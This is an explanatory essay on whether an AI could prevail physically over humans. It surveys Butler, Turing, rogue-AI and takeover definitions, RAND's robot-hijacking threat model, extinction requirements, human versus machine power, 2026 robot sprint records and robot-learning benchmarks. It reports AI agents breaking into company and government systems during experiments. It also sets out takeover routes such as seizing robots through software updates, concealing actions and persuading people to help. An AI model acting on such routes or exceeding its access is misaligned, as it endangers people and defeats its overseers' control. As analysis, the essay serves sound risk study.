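# Physical strength, robot bodies and human-operated machines in a conflict between humans and AI

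## The question and the terms it needs

In a conflict between humans and an artificial intelligence (AI), an AI system acts against people and the people try to stop it. Writers discussed the possibility long before any such system existed, and in 2026 it became a news story. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) lists some of the incidents: OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the software company Hugging Face and into government sites, Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of four companies, and Google's Gemini got into those of three more during security experiments.

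These agents were software running on chips, and they broke into other people's computers. Whether an AI could also beat people in the physical world is a separate question, and most people who hear it have an answer ready. Three such answers each start from a fact but reach incompatible conclusions. Some think people would lose because machines are far stronger. Some conclude that an AI cannot hurt anyone because it has no body. Others reply that the sides are even because people have machines too, including bulldozers and fighter jets.

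### Force, access and control of tools

People who argue from strength usually picture one person facing one robot. Elon Musk seems to have had that picture in mind when he presented Tesla's humanoid robot, a machine shaped roughly like a person, in August 2021. It was meant to be 5 feet 8 inches tall, lift 150 pounds (68 kg) and run at five miles an hour (8 km/h). Fortune (2021) reported Musk as saying that Tesla was designing it so that people could run away from it or overpower it. These were plans for a robot that Musk said probably wouldn't work at first, so they aren't evidence of how strong robots are. But they show that the worry is about force, meaning how hard a body can push, lift or strike, and about whether another body can get away. People who find a slow, weak robot reassuring are assuming that the conflict would be a fight or a chase at close quarters.

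People who object that AI has no body are talking about access to the physical world. In the online essay *Memetic Judo #2*, they argue roughly that an AI can do very little to the real world as long as nobody puts it inside robots, and that it would probably not turn on people anyway while it needs them to maintain its servers and power supply. The essay also gives a short reply from Karl von Wendt, that a human dictator could not invade another country on his own either. This is a good answer to the idea that power has to come from one's own muscles. It also weakens the point about dependence, since a dictator needs farmers and electricians and still rules them. But a dictator has police, salaries and habits of obedience to rely on, and the comparison does not explain how an AI would get any of these.

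*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, makes the stronger claim that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection", because it could pay or manipulate people to act for it. It adds that humans control tigers by being smarter, not by being stronger. That is true, but people keep tigers behind fences they built with their hands. The comparison supports the view that intelligence beats strength when the more intelligent side can already build and use things, but it is weaker support for the view that an internet connection is enough.

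The belief that human-operated machines would even out the two sides' physical strength assumes that humans would control those machines. A truck adds to the strength of whoever controls it, who may not be its owner. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, compares the millions of robots now in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines, to the limbs of a body whose brain could eventually be AI. It warns that whoever captures the software would also control the robots, possibly millions of them through one software update. The paper considers a future AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and it focuses more on robots than on machines that a person steers, so it does not establish how many of today's trucks and aircraft an AI could seize. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that every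 machine people own would add to the human side's strength.

### Butler and Turing

All three ideas are older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius" in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler argued that people were building the creature that would succeed them in "the supremacy of the earth". Drawing on Darwin, he reasoned that machines change over generations as animals do, but that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He wrote that people keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and that this ability will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He concluded that humans will in time be the inferior race.

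In Butler's account, this happens without a battle. People become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them and to turn their wreckage into new machines. If mankind vanished, he wrote, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without animals, or worse. He said this reasoning would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that factories were already using machinery to make machinery.

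Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and says that if people find such a war impossible, this proves their servitude has already begun. The letter is satirical and its biology is partly a joke (he imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines"), so nobody should treat it as a forecast. But Butler makes a serious point about switching machines off, which is that people may be strong enough to destroy them and still be unable to live with the result.

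Two years later Butler replied to his own argument in *Lucubratio Ebria*, printed in The Press on 29 July 1865. He called it a mistake to regard machines as separate beings and to expect their triumph over mankind. He saw them as extra limbs. A stick lengthens the arm, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". This is an early form of the idea that people have machines too. It goes further than the modern version, because it treats machines as parts of people, so they cannot form an opposing side.

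Butler worked both positions into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which one author wants to get rid of machines and another defends them as limbs outside the body. According to the entry on Butler at Critical Posthumanism, an academic website, the two agree on more than it seems, because both regard a machine as an object that is, or at least ought to be, under full human control. A 1935 article in The Press, also headed *Darwin Among the Machines*, traced the ideas of *Erewhon* to the 1863 letter and ranked the letter as the most notable of Butler's contributions to the newspaper.

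In *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would follow if a machine could think better than people do. He said that even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", people should feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the danger remote but not astronomically remote, and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. In a second talk from about the same date, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so "at some stage" one should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*.

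Turing granted only for the sake of argument that people could turn off the power, and he did not discuss whether it would work, though people sometimes cite the remark as a proposed safeguard. He gave the machines in these passages no limbs or weapons, and their only advantage is in thinking. Historians disagree about how much of this he meant seriously and how much was meant to tease intellectuals who feared for their standing.

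### Rogue AI and takeover

A rogue AI is an AI system that both pursues goals against the will of the people responsible for it and resists correction. For example, an email assistant would be rogue if its owner told it to stop sending messages and it carried on from an account the owner did not know about. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist to somebody else's AI assistant, and he does not count that assistant as rogue. He is right under this definition if the assistant was doing what its owner wanted, because it then disadvantaged a stranger without defying anyone responsible for it.

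Several experts would not apply the word "rogue" to the larger incidents of 2026 either. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured test environments. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributed the Hugging Face break-in to negligence. A law and ethics scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire rejects the term outright, arguing that only humans go rogue and that the headlines excuse the companies. The scholar thinks software with a fixed objective and no stated limits will try every option, as the military computer does in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

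These are fair points about blame, but they matter less for the physical question, because a system that pursues a badly specified objective through a city's water supply does the same damage whatever we call it. The definition does not require malice or consciousness. A heat-seeking missile, an example from the Future of Life Institute, has a goal in the only sense needed here. The sceptics' account does change the prospect of stopping the system, since software that follows careless instructions has no reason to resist a correction unless resisting helps it finish the task.

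Takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, hold decisive power, whether or not people survive. Similarly, when one company buys another, the staff and machines keep working, but someone else makes the final decisions. The press also uses the word more loosely. The "internet takeover" that Gulf News describes would mean attacks on power grids, water, transport and banks, which could be a disaster without being a takeover in the sense used here. In 2024 a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world without giving anyone power over others.

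### Bodies, actuators and channels

Embodiment means having a body with sensors and moving parts through which a system perceives and acts. A robot vacuum cleaner is embodied because it has a bumper that detects a table leg and wheels that move it away. An actuator is a part that turns a signal into physical movement or force, such as a motor, a valve or a switch. It doesn't have to be part of a body; the motor that opens a garage door is an actuator. A physical channel is broader still, covering any route by which the output of software changes something in the physical world, including a route that runs through people. When a driver follows a navigation app's instruction to turn left, the app's output changes the car's direction even though the app has no control over the steering.

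So a system without a body can still have actuators within reach, and a system with neither can still have a channel. A chatbot has no body, but that doesn't settle whether it has actuators within reach or a channel.

A human-operated machine is one whose actions a person decides moment by moment, either on board, like a forklift driver, or at a distance, like someone flying a hobby drone. An autonomous machine chooses its own movements without a person steering it, as a robot lawnmower does. Neither term describes intelligence or loyalty; the lawnmower is autonomous but neither clever nor rogue. Some machines change category during a journey, such as a car that is human-operated in a side street and may be close to autonomous on a motorway. A human-operated machine can still depend on software to pass the operator's commands to the motors, which matters a lot when the opponent is good at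 breaking into software.

The claim that a mind needs a body to become intelligent is different from the claim that it needs a body to have power. Butler held a version of the first. In his 1865 essay for The Press, he wrote that the mind grew because the body grew, and above all because people had hands to handle things with. He thought the bee had not advanced because it lacked a hand. Yet in the same essay he measured a rich man's strength by the horsepower his money could set in motion, since a rich man can hire strength that his own body lacks. One can therefore believe that intelligence starts with hands and also that power does not depend on having them. Evidence on whether machines can learn to think without bodies does not settle what a machine that can already think could do without one.

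### What "winning" can mean

People who argue over whether an AI could win often mean different things by "win." There are at least four kinds of victory, and they require different physical means.

Local damage requires the least, because one channel in one place is enough, such as a hijacked car or a valve that opens at the wrong time. Vermeer and colleagues rank attacks through robots on a scale that runs from intimidation to violence, considerable damage and catastrophic damage. They judge that an individual attacker could cause a single mass-casualty event, but that catastrophic damage would take an organised group or something with the resources of a state, a category in which they also consider misaligned AI. Their example is a hypothetical coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would endanger a million people and disrupt a third of US container shipping.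 Even if the attack happened as they describe, the United States would still have a government and an army.

To hold power over people, an AI would have to keep controlling things they cannot do without, or keep commanding people who will enforce its decisions, and it would have to prevent anyone from shutting it down. It would not have to replace human workers. Butler's machines rule a world in which humans do all the maintenance, and a ruler that depends on people in this way benefits from keeping them alive and working.

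Killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who also led the robotics paper, described how he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They judged that firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team still found it conceivable that engineered pandemics, or greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, could cause extinction, though either route would be immensely difficult.

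Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because some communities would cut themselves off, and somebody or something would have to pursue them after the economy had collapsed. The article reports three people's reasoning about hypothetical cases, and addresses whether extinction is feasible, not how probable it is. Still, the reasoning behind the last requirement seems sound for any plan that needs follow-up.

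An AI would need the most equipment to survive after the conflict. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems that have enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without any human labour, physical or mental. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she says this includes factories, mines, chip plants, and robots to run all of them. If a plague killed every human, a self-sufficient system would keep itself in repair, while any other system would run only until its parts wore out.

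That prospect would restrain an AI whose goals require it to go on existing, but not one that could reach its goal first and didn't need to exist afterward. An AI that lacks mines and robots could also try to rule the people who do the mining, so it wouldn't have to choose between obeying humans and destroying itself.

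## How strong people and machines are, and what strength decides

The argument from strength is correct that machines are much stronger than people. The gap depends partly on how long the effort lasts, because muscles, unlike engines, tire within seconds when working at their peak.

### Muscles and engines

Power is the rate of doing work. One watt is roughly the power needed to raise a 100-gram apple by one metre every second. *Marks' Standard Handbook for Mechanical Engineers* puts a healthy labourer's output over an eight-hour shift at about 75 watts, enough to lift 7.6 kilograms by one metre every second. A top racing cyclist can hold about 400 watts for an hour.

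People can produce much more than that in a short burst. Hernández Gómez, Marquina and Gómez (2013), in *On the performance of Usain Bolt in the 100 m sprint*, modelled Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds and calculated that his power peaked at about 2,600 watts, less than a second after the start. An electric kettle draws about the same power. Bolt's top speed was about 44 km/h, and he could hold it for only a small part of the race.

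The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends that workers lift no more than 23 kilograms, even in ideal conditions. The Icelandic strongman Hafþór Björnsson raised 501 kilograms from the floor to his hips in 2020 and has lifted slightly more since. An ordinary warehouse forklift can raise two tonnes or more to a high shelf and repeat the lift a minute later.

The engine of a small car produces about 75 kilowatts at full power, as much as 1,000 labourers. A large diesel freight locomotive produces over 3,000 kilowatts, and the biggest ship engines produce about 80,000, more than a million labourers could. A ship engine can also run near full power for days.

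### One excavator, and everyone on Earth

An excavator of the size used to dig foundations for houses and offices weighs about 20 tonnes. Its engine produces about 112 kilowatts (150 horsepower), as much power as about 1,500 labourers working at 75 watts each.

That figure is based on the engine's power, and comparing the amount of earth dug gives a smaller one. The hydraulic system turns much of the engine's work into heat, the machine has to lift its own heavy arm with every scoop, and the engine rarely runs at full power all day. An excavator with a one-cubic-metre bucket might dig 100 cubic metres an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour day. Planners of road works dug by hand usually allow three to five cubic metres per worker per day. By that measure the machine replaces about 200 people, though that many people would get in each other's way around one hole.

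If all 8 billion people each produced 75 watts, together they would produce 0.6 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). The world's primary energy supply is 600 to 650 exajoules a year, depending on which agency counts it and how. Averaged over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, that is about 20 terawatts, more than thirty times as much.

Both numbers are too high for a comparison of strength. The human one includes output from babies and very old people, and from hours when people would be asleep. If 5 billion adults each worked an eight-hour shift every day, their average output over 24 hours would be about 0.125 terawatts.

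The figure of 20 terawatts is too high for mechanical power because it counts primary energy, which is the energy in coal, oil, gas, uranium, wind and other sources before conversion. A car engine turns only roughly a quarter to a third of the energy in its fuel into motion, and much of the world's gas and coal is used to heat buildings and furnaces. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and motors use about half of it. Transport burns nearly 4 terawatts of fuel to produce about 1 terawatt of motion. Adding the two gives a rough estimate of 2.5 to 3 terawatts of mechanical power.

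Machines do about twenty times as much mechanical work as all the world's adults could do by hand. The ratio of fuel energy to food energy is nearly the same. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 116 watts, so 8 billion people take in about 0.9 terawatts, while machines take in 20. If people lost the use of every engine and motor, they would lose around 95 per cent of the physical work their societies now depend on.

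### Robot runners in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots, the kind people imagine fighting, were slow until recently. Only six of the 21 robots in Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, held in April 2025, finished the race, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Generous rules let teams change batteries during the race and bring in backup robots, according to the Beijing government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025).

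At the second race, on 19 April 2026, a robot called Lightning from the Chinese phone company Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating autonomously. A month earlier, the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon. Another Honor robot, which a person operated remotely, finished in 48:19 (Mint, 2026). It did not win because the organisers multiplied the times of remotely operated robots by 1.2 to encourage autonomy (The Next Web, *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record*, 2026), which raised its time to about 58 minutes. Around 40 per cent of the teams entered autonomous robots.

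Lightning hit a barricade near the finish and fell, and staff had to lift it back onto its feet before it could complete the race. BGR notes that the rules allowed this and that teams picked robots up off the road throughout the event. Another robot fell at the start line. A third broke to pieces in a fall and left on a stretcher, according to CBS News (2026), which also reported that the robots ran on a parallel course to keep them from colliding with the human runners. A human runner who needed lifting off the ground would normally be out of contention for a record. Still, the fall probably slowed Lightning, and it beat the fastest man in Beijing that day by more than 17 minutes.

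A new version of the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record on 22 August at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, finishing in 9.39 seconds. It ran 8.86 seconds in a semifinal on 25 August. The next day a robot of the same model won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

The robot that ran the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds steered itself, but a human operator started it and stopped it after the finish line. Beijing Daily (2026) had announced in April that the event would become fully autonomous. According to *解码机器人赛跑* (2026), an explainer from the Beijing News (新京报), the operator sent the command to run on hearing the starting gun, and from then on the rules allowed no human steering. A sensor on the robot's head located it to within centimetres on a three-dimensional map of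 the hall, made before the race, and it followed a planned path along its lane. In 2025 most of the autonomous robots had followed the white lane markings by camera and often strayed from them. Operators had run behind the robots with remote controls, but no operator could have kept up with the 2026 robot.

Tiangong Ultra was therefore an autonomous machine during the race because it controlled its own steps, but people had chosen its route and removed nearly everything unpredictable. It also had trouble stopping, and after the 8.86-second run it crashed into the barrier behind the finish, fell over and gave off sparks, according to Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint*. After the final, AP saw staff spray several robots with fire extinguishers and carry almost all the runners away on stretchers. The winner had averaged 11.6 metres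 per second, and hitting a wall at that speed is like hitting the ground after a fall of nearly seven metres.

The times for the 400 and 1,500 metres, from 新京报's *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026), show similar gains:

| Distance | Human record | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.58 s | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| 400 m | 43.03 s | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s |
| 1,500 m | 3:26.00 | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 |
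| Half-marathon | 57:20 | 2:40:42 | 50:26 (autonomous), 48:19 (remotely operated) |

In 2021 Musk said that people would be able to run away from Tesla's robot, which was meant to reach 8 km/h. The humanoid that won the sprint in Beijing averaged nearly 42 km/h. Nobody can outrun the fastest humanoids on a flat, clear surface any more, but most humanoids are not built like these. Tiangong Ultra is a special athletics model with a light frame and a streamlined body. One of its developers claimed to Beijing News (新京报) that its joints can produce enough torque (turning force) for a small electric car.

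Cars and motorcycles could beat all of these times long ago, but the records are impressive because balancing on two legs at that speed is difficult. Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone for that reason in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). He said it is harder, and more useful, for a robot to stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes. A competitor in the half-marathon told reporters that robots now have Mike Tyson's body but lack Stephen Hawking's brain. The races only partly support the claim about the body, because running doesn't test what a robot can do with its hands or how long it lasts without repairs.

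### Does the stronger side win?

The argument from strength holds only if machines are stronger than people, the machines would act for the AI, and the stronger side wins a conflict. Machines are undoubtedly stronger, as the figures for engines show. Whether they would act for the AI depends on who controls them. But the assumption that the stronger side wins has often been wrong. For example, a child can lead a carthorse that is much stronger than the child.

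One horsepower is 746 watts, about as much power as ten labourers produce, yet people have ridden horses and harnessed them to ploughs for thousands of years. Elephants haul logs for people a fiftieth of their weight. Chimpanzees are another common example of animals stronger than people, although their strength is often exaggerated. In the 1920s the biologist John Bauman reported that a chimpanzee called Suzette had pulled 1,260 pounds (572 kg) on a measuring device, and popular accounts still say that chimpanzees are several times as strong as people.

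O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017) tested this more carefully in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution*. They measured the force and speed of single muscle fibres from chimpanzees, then used a computer model to estimate that a chimpanzee muscle is about 1.35 times as powerful as a human muscle of the same size. This is mainly because chimpanzee muscle has more fast-twitch fibres, which contract quickly but tire sooner. Chimpanzees also weigh less than most adult humans, so a strong man might equal one in some tests. The difference in power between chimpanzees and humans is small compared with that between a person and an excavator. Even so, humans keep chimpanzees in zoos and laboratories despite the chimpanzees' stronger muscles.

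Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar point about a stronger ape, the gorilla. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he describes the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell asks whether humans could keep their power and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. People cleared the gorillas' forests, hunted them with weapons and later set up reserves, and the gorillas' strength was of no use against any of this.

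The gorilla problem is a good reason to reject the rule that the stronger side wins, but it doesn't establish that the more intelligent side always does. Mosquitoes are much less intelligent than people, but they are numerous, breed fast and are hard to find, and the malaria they carry kills around 600,000 people a year. People also build AI systems and supply their electricity, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans and never had a way of switching them off. The gorilla problem shows that a physically weaker species can end up in charge, but not how likely that is between people and machines.

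### Intelligence, culture and cooperation

Another objection to Russell's comparison is that it attributes human dominance to the wrong trait. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people came to dominate the planet because they learn from each other and accumulate more knowledge over generations than any one person could have invented, not because individuals are so clever. One of his examples is John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 with two well-equipped ships. Ice trapped them in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone still aboard eventually died, in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The sailors were presumably no less intelligent than the Inuit, but nobody had taught them how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes.

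Experiments with young children fit this view. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the results of giving the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at most tasks about space, quantities and causes, but far better at social ones, such as copying a solution that someone had shown them. This is weaker evidence about adults, who reason much better than any ape. But adults have had decades of teaching from other people, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from that teaching.

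Henrich had earlier published a mathematical model of how knowledge accumulates. Suppose that everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, by a typical amount α. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so now and then a learner happens to do better than the teacher. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

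where ln N is the natural logarithm of the group's size. A larger group has more lucky learners, and everyone can copy the luckiest one next time. If α is five times β, skill grows only in groups of more than about 83 people. If α is seven times β, because the skill is harder to copy, the group needs more than about 616. Smaller groups gradually lose the skill. Not all archaeologists accept that this happened in practice. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued that the evidence does not support a link between population and technology. The equation shows how numbers could matter, and it leaves open how much they did.

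If Henrich is right, a single AI that is more intelligent than any person would not automatically dominate people. An unusually clever human alone in a forest, without tools or education, doesn't dominate gorillas either. This somewhat weakens the argument behind the gorilla problem, at least when it is applied to one brilliant machine against humanity.

Henrich's model is less reassuring about many AI systems that share what they know. Developers train them on a large part of what people have written down, so they don't have to rediscover it. They can also copy a skill perfectly, which makes α zero, so they would lose nothing from one generation to the next. But exact copies don't vary, which makes β zero as well, and the equation then gives no growth. A million identical programs doing the same task would preserve a skill without improving it. To improve it, they would need to work on different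 problems and share their discoveries, as Turing expected when he imagined thinking machines that sharpened their wits in conversation. Programs can share discoveries faster than people can, since one that learns something useful can send it to all the others in seconds. Henrich built his model for human learners, so applying it to AI is an analogy and not a forecast.

Culture also includes things that can't be sent as information, such as a welder's manual skill and the roads and factories that earlier generations built. An AI may know how to make a crane without having one. AI systems that share knowledge might also obstruct one another if their goals differ, as people often do. So the cultural objection shifts the question from how clever one machine is to how well many machines cooperate and whether they can turn what they know into equipment.

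### Where strength does decide

Humans overcame stronger animals with spears, traps and eventually guns, which gave them force that their muscles lacked. Pulling a rifle's trigger takes about 25 newtons, the force needed to hold up a 2.5-kilogram bag, but the bullet leaves with well over 1,000 joules of energy. Once people had such weapons, it mattered little which side was physically stronger. But someone still has to make the rifle and carry it to where it is needed, and strength matters a lot for both.

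Strength matters most directly when an unarmed person is within reach of a machine. Factories traditionally put fences around industrial robots for this reason. For robots that share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force pressing against a worker's face to 65 newtons, about the weight of 6.6 kilograms. Engineers have to restrict the robot's force to stay under this limit. Even a robot with no intelligence could injure someone if it exceeded such limits, and a person who tried to wrestle with it would probably lose. But its strength gives it no advantage over people who are out of its reach or behind an obstacle it can't get past.

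In construction, strength decides how much a side can build before the other side reacts. An AI building its own mines, power plants and chip factories would need powered machines to move millions of tonnes of earth, steel and concrete, however well it planned the work. People building defences or repairing a damaged dam would need the same machines. A few hundred workers with shovels can do an excavator's work for a day, but not the work of all the equipment on a large building site.

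The difference is even greater in transport, because lorries have wheels and good roads as well as powerful engines. A porter who carries 25 kilograms over 25 kilometres in a day does 0.625 tonne-kilometres of work (tonnes multiplied by kilometres). A lorry that carries 25 tonnes over 600 kilometres does 15,000, as much as 24,000 porters. Large cities get their food by lorry and train every day. If these stopped, their residents could not carry enough food in from the countryside, however strong they were.

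## What robot bodies can and cannot do

An excavator can dig all day but cannot change its own oil filter or replace a burst hose. Those jobs need dexterous manipulation, the ability to handle varied objects with fine control of force and position, as human hands do. The fastest robots now outrun people, but robots are still clumsy with their hands. How clumsy they seem depends a lot on the task and who runs the test.

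### From camera to motor

Developers now usually build general-purpose robots around a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further until it can produce robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on these models and related systems.

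Suppose that someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink. Cameras on the robot take pictures, and sensors in its joints measure how far each one is bent. Kadam and Parsa write the model's input at time t as

o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t]

where I_t stands for the camera images, ℓ_t for the instruction and q_t for the state of the joints. The output is a "chunk" of H actions for the next moments,

A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}]

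and each action is a list of numbers, such as a target angle for every joint. There are many good ways to reach for a cup, so the model learns a probability distribution over chunks, written π(A_t | o_t), and the robot carries out one chunk drawn from it. Many recent models use flow matching for this, a method that starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they describe a smooth movement.

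GR00T N1, a model from the chip company NVIDIA for controlling humanoid robots, computes a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds. At 120 actions per second, the robot takes 133 milliseconds to carry them out, so the model can compute the next chunk while the robot is still moving. A slower model can make the robot pause or jerk between chunks.

A simpler layer turns the targets into force. Each joint has a controller that compares the target angle with the measured one, typically hundreds of times a second or more, and sets the motor's torque. A common rule is

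τ = K_p(θ_target − θ) − K_d·v

where τ is the torque, θ the measured angle, v the speed at which the joint is turning, and K_p and K_d are constants that engineers choose. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it so that it doesn't overshoot. The motor draws current from the battery and usually turns the joint through gears. On a robot with legs, a separate program often keeps it balanced.

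The neural network that controls a robot often runs outside it. Kadam and Parsa found that the main computation ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud in every system whose developers named their hardware. Most of these are research systems, and some commercial humanoids carry their own processors. But a robot that receives its movement commands over Wi-Fi stops being useful when somebody cuts the connection.

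Most of the models also act only on what the cameras currently show. A robot that has salted the soup may salt it again, because salted soup looks the same as unsalted soup. Some newer systems store selected images, so they can do tasks that require remembering several minutes of events.

### Learning from demonstrations, simulation and mistakes

To teach a robot by demonstration, a person steers it remotely through a task while a computer records the images and movements. A neural network then learns to predict the person's next movements from the images. But a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger one. Predicting a sequence of movements at a time reduces this problem.

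Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA's developers used about 20,000 hours. Ten people working full time would need roughly a year to record 20,000 hours, so developers also look for data that is easier to collect. NVIDIA added 20,000 hours of video from cameras worn by people as they used their hands. Filming people doesn't require a robot, but video doesn't record how hard they squeeze.

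In simulation, a program calculates how the robot and the objects would move, and thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. Qwen-VLA used 7.2 million simulated attempts. Simulators are less accurate for cloth, liquids and friction, which matter a lot in a kitchen.

Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. One network estimates how well an attempt will turn out, and an action's "advantage" is how much better things went than that estimate. The robot's model learns to link actions with their advantages, and operators then instruct it to produce high-advantage actions. Kadam and Parsa report that on the hardest of these tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

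### Company results and outside tests

Physical Intelligence makes some of the broadest claims about robots in unfamiliar places. Its paper *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that follows instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it never trained in. The paper reports that the model folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never trained on laundry, as well as expert operators did when they first steered that robot through the task. The model could also do a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, while a person talked it through the steps. The developers could then use those instructions to train a version that did the whole task by itself.

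These results are important because earlier models often needed retraining for each new task. But the company chose the tasks and ran the tests, and a model can do much worse on tasks chosen by others. Physical Intelligence had shown one of its earlier models, π0.5, cleaning homes it had never seen. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded only 12.7 per cent of the time on RoboChallenge, a public test with set tasks on physical robots. That paper comes from the developers of a competing model, StarVLA-α, which succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time.

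In *Foresight* (2026), researchers ran several published models on real robot arms to collect examples for a program that detects failures. They had little reason to make the models look good, and a task with many failures would have been useful to them.

| Model | Task on a physical arm | Attempts | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11 table-top tasks | several per task | 12.7% | StarVLA-α |
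| StarVLA-α | the same 11 tasks | several per task | 33.6% | StarVLA-α |
| π0.5 | arranging objects | 40 | 22% | Foresight |
| SmolVLA | arranging objects | 40 | 65% | Foresight |
| GR00T N1.5 | picking up three toys | 44 | 48% | Foresight |
| ACT | precise task with Lego | 40 | 8% | Foresight |

SmolVLA has fewer than half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the newest models from Physical Intelligence, but it did better than π0.5 at arranging objects. However, forty attempts is a small sample. A robot that succeeds in 65 per cent of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 78 per cent. *X2Real* (2026) explains that researchers rarely run thousands of trials because somebody has to set up the scene, watch for accidents and judge the result each time.

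*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to share this work and reduce bias. Evaluators at seven universities each set up a scene, chose a task and ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which. They made 612 comparisons of seven models, on an arm with a two-finger gripper. Three of the researchers also worked on π0.7, so the project isn't fully independent of the industry, but the blind design makes it hard to favour a model. The resulting ranking shows which models are better, but not whether the best one is good enough for a job.

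### Why the scores differ so much

Robot control models can score nearly perfectly in simulation. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. Kadam and Parsa reviewed evidence that some models with such scores fail after small changes to the scene, which suggests that they learned details of the test more than the general skill.

Success rates are much lower on harder benchmarks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a paper by the developers of the VLAct model, reports that VLAct had the sixth-best success rate of 35 models on a public leaderboard on 24 August 2026, at about 7.6 per cent. StarVLA-α succeeded about 3.2 per cent of the time there, compared with 33.6 per cent on RoboChallenge. *Evo-DexBench* (2026) covers 30 tasks for robot hands with fingers. The best model, again π0.5, succeeded in 24.4 per cent of attempts, and no model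 averaged more than 15 per cent on the tasks meant to test whether skills carry over to related jobs.

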